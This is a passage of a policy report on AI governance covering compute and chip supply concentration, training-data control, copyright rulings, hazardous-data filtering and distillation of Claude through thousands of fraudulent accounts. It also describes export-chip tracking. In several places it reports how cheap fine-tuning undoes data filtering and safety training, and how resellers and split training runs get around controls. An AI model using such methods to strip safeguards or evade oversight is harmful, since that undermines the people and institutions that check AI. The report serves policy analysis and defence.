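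In May 2026, before it had these detailed estimates, Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The later estimates, which total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, are consistent with this. That total is 38 per cent of the 16 million running worldwide if chips take three months to go from sale to operation. If they take six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to about half. That share is probably too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips that DeepMind and Meta had running.

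The rest of the compute goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Much of it runs systems that select what people see online. Meta uses big models to select posts and advertisements for Instagram and Facebook, and analysts estimated in mid-2025 that this took about half of its chips or slightly more.

Who uses AI chips can change much faster than who owns them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The chips stayed in place and SpaceX still owned them, but a competitor now used them.

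OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing faster than everyone else. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years. This can't continue for long, because they would run out of other people's chips to rent, and their growth would then depend on how fast the industry could make new ones.

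Concentration in the use of AI chips matters most to regulators of AI developers, such as the European Union's AI Office and the US states with frontier AI laws. Rules for these five companies would cover many of the most capable models but less than half of the world's AI compute.

### Which stage limits output

The bottleneck in AI chip production has moved at least once in two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the components of chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. In late 2024 and early 2025, these four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, so they could not have made more chips even if they had ordered more processors. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to 80 to 85 per cent.

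Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. The four designers used almost the entire supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of the year, partly because newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has more than twice the memory of its earlier H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the designers' spending on chip components, up from half at the start of 2024. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in their yearly spending on components.

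The supply of advanced processors, which process data, limited AI chip production less than the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores it. The four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, from which processors are made, in 2024 and 2025, because phones, laptops and networking equipment need them too. TSMC's factories were busy, but an AI company could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker. It could not get more HBM by outbidding other industries, because almost all HBM already goes to AI.

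A separate calculation by Epoch AI gives slightly different figures for 2025: over 90 per cent for both packaging and HBM, and about 12 per cent for logic. It allows for the time between making a part and shipping the finished chip, which is about 16 weeks for processors. Wafer prices and the number of good chips per wafer are also estimates, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. Such errors cannot explain the much larger gap between logic and the other two parts.

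Memory still appears to be the main limit at the end of 2026. In May, all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) found supply growing in August but forecast a sharp rise in average prices in 2027 as newer memory takes over, which does not suggest a glut.

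The supply of logic chips is also tightening. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nanometres, where it competes directly with phone chips for manufacturing capacity. Expanding memory production also affects logic, because both kinds of factory buy machines from ASML, and each accounts for about half of ASML's system sales.

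The bottleneck matters to governments because a small change in supply there has the largest effect on the number of finished chips. An extra logic wafer yields no more AI chips if there is no memory to put beside the processors. The bottleneck can shift within a year, so a policy designed around memory in 2026 may target the wrong part by 2028.

### China's separate chain

China is building its own version of most of these stages, partly because US export controls have cut it off from the best foreign products. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about a fifth of what Google had. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon, which Epoch AI has since added to its sales data. Chinese companies have millions fewer chips than the American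 hyperscalers, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could come close to making up the difference.

Design is the strongest part of the Chinese chain. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's main source of AI computing power. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports a TrendForce forecast that domestic chip suppliers would have 56 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46 per cent in 2025. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up another 23 per cent, and foreign suppliers would fall from 34 to 21 per cent. These shares don't show that the chips are equally good. In July, Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia still led in frontier training, where the demands are highest.

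China is weaker at fabrication. SMIC, its largest foundry, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of a fault. A phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor appeared in 2023, five years after TSMC's first 7-nanometre processor. SMIC's revenue rose by 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $3 billion, but TrendForce attributes this largely to PCs, notebooks, networking and supporting chips for AI servers, not to AI processors.

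China relies mostly on imports even for older types of chipmaking machine. It accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's machine sales in 2025, down from 41 per cent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese firms are also reportedly upgrading some of these machines through the grey market, the site adds. A country that depends on imported machines also needs foreign parts and servicing.

The weakest point in China's AI chip supply in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 alone, just before new US controls closed the market, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China. At eight stacks per chip, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C, this would be enough for about 875,000 chips. A stockpile of that size can hide a shortage until it runs out.

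ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the most likely domestic replacement. It raised its share of the worldwide market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to mid-2026. HBM is made by stacking DRAM chips, which takes a separate skill from making them. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has started making HBM3E in small quantities. Its yield in October was only 20 to 30 per cent, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). At that rate, CXMT has to build about three to five stacks to get one that works.

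CXMT plans to start production anyway, which makes sense because its customers have few alternatives and its engineers need the practice. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. CXMT could begin mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. That would be about three years after SK Hynix, which by then will be selling the next generation, HBM4.

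## How data is concentrated and how far it can be controlled

Unlike a stockpile of memory chips, a dataset is not used up. FineWeb, a free collection of cleaned web text from Hugging Face, contains about 15 trillion tokens, enough to train the hypothetical model described earlier. It takes up about 44 terabytes, so a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could carry it to another country in about ten hours. Hugging Face would still have its copy, and border officials would not notice the transfer. Data are also becoming easier to synthesise, which *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists among the reasons they are hard to govern.

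The work that goes into a dataset is scarcer than the data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that curating, documenting and hosting a dataset take labour and infrastructure. A government is very unlikely to be able to recall a public dataset, but it can regulate a company that collects, cleans or sells one.

### Five kinds of training data

The think tank Open Future (2025) describes data as both abundant and scarce. Most generative models are built on data from the open web, but access to proprietary data still gives a developer an advantage. The ratings in the table are rough judgements because companies keep most datasets and contracts secret.

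| Kind of data | Who controls it | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Public web | Millions of separate sites | Low |
| Licensed archives | Publishers, forums and image libraries | Moderate |
| User interactions | Providers of popular AI products | High |
| Expert-written examples and reinforcement-learning tasks | Specialist suppliers and the developers that hire them | Moderate to high |
| Synthetic data | Anyone with a capable model and the compute to run it | Similar to that of models and compute |

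Owners of large archives can sell the same material several times. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to users' posts, and a few months later Reddit made a similar、deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's five-year agreement with the newspaper publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million.

Records of user interactions are harder to buy. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees what people ask, which answers they reject and how they correct mistakes. A new competitor has no such records and needs a good product before it can start collecting them.

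Developers also pay experts to write example answers and to design reinforcement-learning tasks, which pair a problem with a way to check the solution. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the data-labelling market was worth $5 billion in 2023. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers. Google and OpenAI, both customers of Scale, then reportedly cut back their work with it. A supplier of training tasks learns what its customers want their next models to do, so Google and OpenAI had good reason to avoid one that a competitor partly owned.

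Synthetic data come from a model. For example, a model might write thousands of programming problems and keep only the solutions that pass a test. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that synthetic data could weaken the governance of both data and compute. A developer that cannot get a particular archive may be able to generate a substitute if it already has a capable model.

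### Websites closing to crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. Site owners can ask some or all crawlers to stay away by posting a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains used in three open training datasets, using archived copies from 2016 to April 2024.

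In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in these datasets came from domains that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest and best-maintained domains, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year. The rise was largest among news sites, from 3 per cent to nearly 45 per cent.

These figures count a domain as closed if it bars any one of the organisations, so most developers lost access to less data than the figures suggest. Among the largest domains in C4, one of the three datasets, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9 per cent of the tokens. Those that barred Anthropic held 13.3 per cent, and those that barred Meta held 4.1 per cent. Only 1 per cent of the tokens were closed to Google's search crawler, which brings readers to sites.

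Compliance with a robots.txt file is also voluntary. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4's tokens, but Longpre and colleagues found that these terms often contradicted the same site's robots.txt and that most crawlers ignored them.

Websites have since gained stronger tools than robots.txt. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way for sites to charge crawlers for access. A server can refuse a crawler that ignores robots.txt, though one disguised as an ordinary visitor may still get in. Blocking doesn't affect copies that developers already have, so it favors established companies over newcomers and academic researchers.

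### Copyright

In the United States, whether a developer needs permission to train on a copyrighted work depends partly on how it obtained its copy. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

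Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors who sued had brought too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Earlier that year, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a company lost a similar case for training a search tool on a competitor's summaries of legal cases.

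The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them. A week earlier, a London court had found that an image model that stored no copies of Getty Images' photographs was not itself an infringing copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a model as "a container of data as well as a function", and mentions researchers who extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023.

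Licensing costs probably favour large developers. The $1.5 billion settlement is slightly more than what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for a month of computing, but it would bankrupt almost any start-up. How much the cost matters depends on what the courts require. At $3,000 a work, a collection of 100,000 books would cost $300 million, but if developers may buy and scan each book for, say, $20, it would cost $2 million.

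Copyright does little about dangerous abilities. It protects the wording of a paper on viruses, while anyone may restate the facts.

### Disclosure

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, which gives outsiders a partial view of what they used. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers must list the main public datasets and give a general description of licensed, user and synthetic data. They must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. A large newspaper can find out from the list of domains whether a developer used its site, but not which articles.

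*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) says developers are least open about their training data, and notes that China requires the data to come from lawful sources. A regulator worried about weapons would need different information, such as what a developer removed from the data and how it checked the result. Several leading developers mention filtering out harmful material, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how much, or how they had evaluated the filtering.

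Hausenloy and colleagues want developers and data vendors to report on their datasets. They also propose canary tokens, unique strings that a data owner hides in a dataset. If a model can complete the string, its developer has almost certainly trained on the data. The tokens would catch careless use more often than deliberate theft, because a developer who finds the string can delete it before training.

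### Removing hazardous material

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained this way would still lack that knowledge after its weights became public. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens.

A program first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen" and flagged the roughly 8 per cent that contained two or more. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents. The weaker filter used a small language model to review those flagged in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones, so that stage lost 5 per cent of its documents instead of 9. The review took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

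The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Anyone who always chose the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, so the researchers removed the questions that models could guess. They also ran a harder version that did not show the options together. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

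Filtered models still answered well when given a passage containing the missing information. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. This weakness is less serious because a person who can find the right passage may gain little from having a model read it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, roughly matching an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth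 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained a model to do badly on medical text at intervals during pretraining. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. Their result is for a model with 1 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a frontier model.

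Filtering protects much less against someone who has the missing data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of chip time.

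Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, assuming the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Compute is hardly an obstacle at that price, so the protection depends on how hard the data are to get.

### Restricting biological datasets

Many viral sequences are public, so anyone can download those that a developer leaves out of a model's training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model on excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities.

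In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed restricting the most dangerous data at the source. They described five Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use new data linking a pathogen's genes to dangerous properties, such as how easily it spreads.

A scheme like this has to start before publication, because nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. It would slow some legitimate work on vaccines and treatments. That delay is easier to justify for a small set of new experimental results than for viral genomes in general, which public health laboratories need to share quickly.

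Hausenloy and colleagues propose better security for sensitive datasets and a requirement that data vendors check who their customers are, both of which would support such restrictions.

### Distillation

A model's outputs are data too, and a provider has to give them to customers to earn money. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. These answers can replace examples that the developer would otherwise have to buy from experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate and widely used method, and that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

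In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

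If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of what the hypothetical model needs for pretraining. Distillation on this scale could therefore replace some of the expensive data used to refine a model, but it could not replace pretraining.

The dispute grew during the year. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to a letter described in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic had first accused. MeriTalk reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens extracted from American models since late 2024. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of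 distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September.

China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese developers.

The accusations come from competitors of the accused or from those competitors' government, but there is also other evidence. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. It also notes that distillation is not illegal. Whether creating fraudulent accounts is legal is a separate question.

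It is harder to say how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, because the disclosures do not measure this, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026) reports that ByteDance barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as providers get better at detecting distillation.

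Providers have responded mainly by watching for unusual patterns of use, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A single request, such as one for a careful data analysis, looks ordinary. Anthropic has built tools to detect these patterns, tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and shared technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies. It is also working on ways to make outputs less useful for training rival models without making them worse for customers.

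Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers get around this. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Providers may be able to stop such direct collection, but Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers purchases of other people's conversations harder to control. A conversation that a genuine customer later sells looks like normal use to the provider.

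### Algorithms and skilled people

Algorithms spread even more easily than data, because a competent team can sometimes reproduce a method from a short paper. Keeping a method secret often delays competitors by only a few months. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without describing its training in detail. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its training method.

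Skilled people are more concentrated than published methods. Among the top fifth of AI researchers in 2022, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, according to the think tank MacroPolo. But 47 per cent had earned their first degree in China, so many could plausibly move between China and other countries.

Changing employers is even easier. California, where several frontier developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law can punish someone who takes files. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for two Chinese companies. But researchers who leave still remember which experiments failed. Stricter limits on where people may work would restrict their freedom and could drive them to other countries.

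### Data or compute

Sastry and colleagues prefer to govern AI through compute rather than data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* objects that rules based on model size reflect an outdated belief that the largest models drive the risk. A smaller model trained on the right data can be just as dangerous in its field.

The protein models illustrate this objection. The largest had 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

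6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Sastry and colleagues accept that specialised models with dangerous abilities may need too little compute for their approach to cover them. For such models, restricting a few sensitive datasets is more promising than counting chips.

The case for governing AI through data is weaker for frontier models. These models learn from so many sources that withholding any one makes little difference, and developers can synthesise some of what they lack. Filtering and reporting also depend on the developer's honesty. A regulator can compare a declared training run with the chips and electricity it used, but has no similar way to check a declared dataset without seeing the data. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues for governing compute and data together, because compute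 can reveal a large training run but not what the model learned from.

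## What governments can do through computing power

Compute governance is the idea that governments can influence how AI develops through the chips it runs on. Sastry and colleagues published its founding statement in February 2024. Tim Hwang had drawn attention to compute in 2018, though in less detail. The 19 contributors to the 2024 paper came from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, and disagreed about which of the policies it describes, if any, would be desirable.

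The argument for governing AI through compute rests on four properties. Compute is detectable because large AI clusters use a lot of power and need permits and a grid connection. The servers in a cluster of 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up the speed and memory of each type. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with only one supplier at some stages.

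Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, well above any other input. Data and algorithms are hard to detect, and skilled people are hard to quantify. A trained model is hard to detect and quantify, which is one reason to act before it is trained. A single copy runs on so few chips that nobody can reliably find them all, and a dangerous model could do harm inside the company that trained it.

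### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. It depends mostly on compute being detectable and quantifiable. If a developer could train a frontier model across hundreds of small, ordinary-looking sites, a regulator watching for large data centres would miss it. Without a common measure for different chips, the regulator could find a cluster but not work out how large a model it could train.

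Visibility also matters between countries. In the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and this "missile gap" created pressure to build more. Secret AI clusters could cause similar fears.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government can subsidise chips for hospitals or universities regardless of who makes them, but it can withhold chips from a buyer only if the buyer cannot get them elsewhere. Withholding therefore requires a way to keep chips from particular buyers and a concentrated supply chain, and it stops working once a rival supply chain produces enough good chips.

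Enforcement means stopping or punishing breaches of the rules. It requires visibility, because a regulator has to know about a breach before acting on it. It also requires excludability, because control over compute lets a regulator cut off access to chips as well as impose ordinary fines. Losing that access does little to stop someone who already has a model's weights and needs only a few chips to run it.

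| Mechanism | Who does what | How a breach shows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of training runs | Developers notify a regulator | The report does not match chip or cloud records | In force in the EU |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers identify large customers and report them | A customer's use does not match its own report | Proposed |
| Chip registry | Makers and sellers record each transfer | An auditor cannot find a registered chip | Proposed |
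| Location verification | Chips answer signals from known servers | A chip answers too slowly or not at all | Demonstrated; a US bill is close to passing |
| Public compute grants | Public bodies give researchers chip time | A project uses its time for something else | In operation |
| Limits built into hardware | Chips refuse or slow down unauthorised work | The chip blocks the breach itself | Research and proposals |

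### Reports of large training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required American companies to tell the federal government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Anyone who owned a computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, had to report the cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

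The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the compute threshold for systemic risk, or after they learn that it will.

A regulator can check such a report against other records. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model used earlier declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the true figure. Its cloud provider's invoices show 9,400 H100s running for 90 days, or about 20 million chip-hours. At peak speed, those chips could have performed:

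(2.03 × 10^7 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the declaration is accurate, the chips ran at about 12 per cent of their peak, when half is achievable. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or using the same chips to serve customers. The mismatch gives the regulator a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove a breach.

Splitting a training run over several sites weakens this mechanism only partly. It would have taken a developer outside the American cluster rule, and it makes a run harder to detect from satellite images or electricity use. But the developer still needs about as many chips, and unless it owns them, a provider still bills it for using them. A reporting rule based on total chip-hours would count that use across all sites.

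A more serious gap is that small models can have dangerous narrow skills. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a three-hundredth of what the hypothetical model needs. The executive order therefore set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but this approach helps only when lawmakers know in advance which fields to worry about. Reports on training also don't cover changes made later, which can be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

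Developers also have reason to worry about their secrets. Competitors who know how much compute went into a model can work out what it would cost to match, and some developers hide such details even from most of their own staff. A regulator that collected these details from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies, and an official who left for a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them.

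### Cloud providers as intermediaries

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their cloud providers have records of what the two companies use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and governments. The providers would protect the models on their servers, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

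Governments could apply rules to cloud providers like the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who opens an account. A provider would confirm the identity of anyone who wanted to rent a very large cluster, then record the number and type of chips, how they were connected and how long they ran. If the total computation passed a set level, the provider would tell the regulator, which could compare the figures with the developer's own report. The regulator could also set conditions on access, such as an audit before a large deployment.

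Computing providers can monitor how customers use their chips without reading the customers' data or code. They already count chip-hours for billing. They can often tell training from inference by the network traffic, because chips that serve the public constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips in training mostly read data stored nearby.

Few customers would face the checks if the threshold were high. The executive order set it at 10^26 FLOP for foreign customers. That much computing costs about $110 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed. No individual buys that much, and hardly any universities or start-ups do. But a fixed threshold covers more customers as prices fall. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule for these checks in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order.

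Cloud providers have a conflict of interest in monitoring AI developers, because they earn money from the customers they would have to report. Sastry and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide who gets access and providers only to carry out the decision. The conflict is stronger where Microsoft, Amazon and Google own stakes in developers that rent from them. Google DeepMind and Meta have no separate provider to check them, because the same company owns the chips and trains the models. Developers who dislike the checks might also move to providers in countries without them.

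### A register of chips

A registry would track who owns each AI chip. The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier that is hard to copy or remove and record the first buyer, and every later seller would record the next buyer. An auditor could then compare the chips in a data centre with the registry. If a chip were missing, its last registered owner would have to account for it. A registry is workable because few factories can make advanced chips, so unregistered production would be hard to hide.

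The best way to mark chips cheaply without damaging them is an open question. Sastry and colleagues also ask how an oppressive government might misuse the ledger, and suggest exempting small buyers. That would leave most of the chip industry unaffected, as they estimate that AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

There is no international registry of AI chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, require notice whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. This would be a smaller step than a registry and would need no new law.

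### Checking where a chip is

Between audits, a registry shows only where a chip should be. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such devices may catch individual smugglers, but they cannot cover millions of chips.

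Location verification uses a signal's travel time to work out how far away a chip could be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. Nothing can make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is in the right region. A slow reply calls for investigation, because a slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is.

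Locating a chip by exchanging pings with it works at least roughly on existing hardware. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up that had an H100 exchange pings with Google data centres around the world and located it to within 500 kilometres. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in northern Vietnam or just across the border in China.

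Verifying a chip's location also requires confirming that the reply comes from the right chip. Current designs rely on a secret key stored on the chip, which an adversary with physical access might be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

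Estimates of the cost differ. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET expects pings to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, and recommends following up the leads with physical inspections. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET's more cautious view seems more realistic, because the system needs servers, inspectors and staff to follow up on every chip that fails to respond, as well as software.

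A chip can be in an approved country and still serve a customer barred from buying it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its work as three separate things to verify. Pings cover only the location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that mandatory tracking does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

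#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted, tampered with or misused a chip.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser than the word "tracking" suggests. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a tracking mechanism for exported chips, and could choose site audits, pings or other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is a good one, because predictable audits are easier to evade. Nuclear inspectors rely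 on short notice for the same reason.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

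Supporters and critics also disagree about privacy. The CAIS Action Fund, which backs the bill, says companies would keep the location data and contact the authorities only when they had credible evidence of a problem. CSET would go further and make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, because a chip may change hands several times. An independent third party certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would catch more violations but also put the location data for all exported chips in one place.

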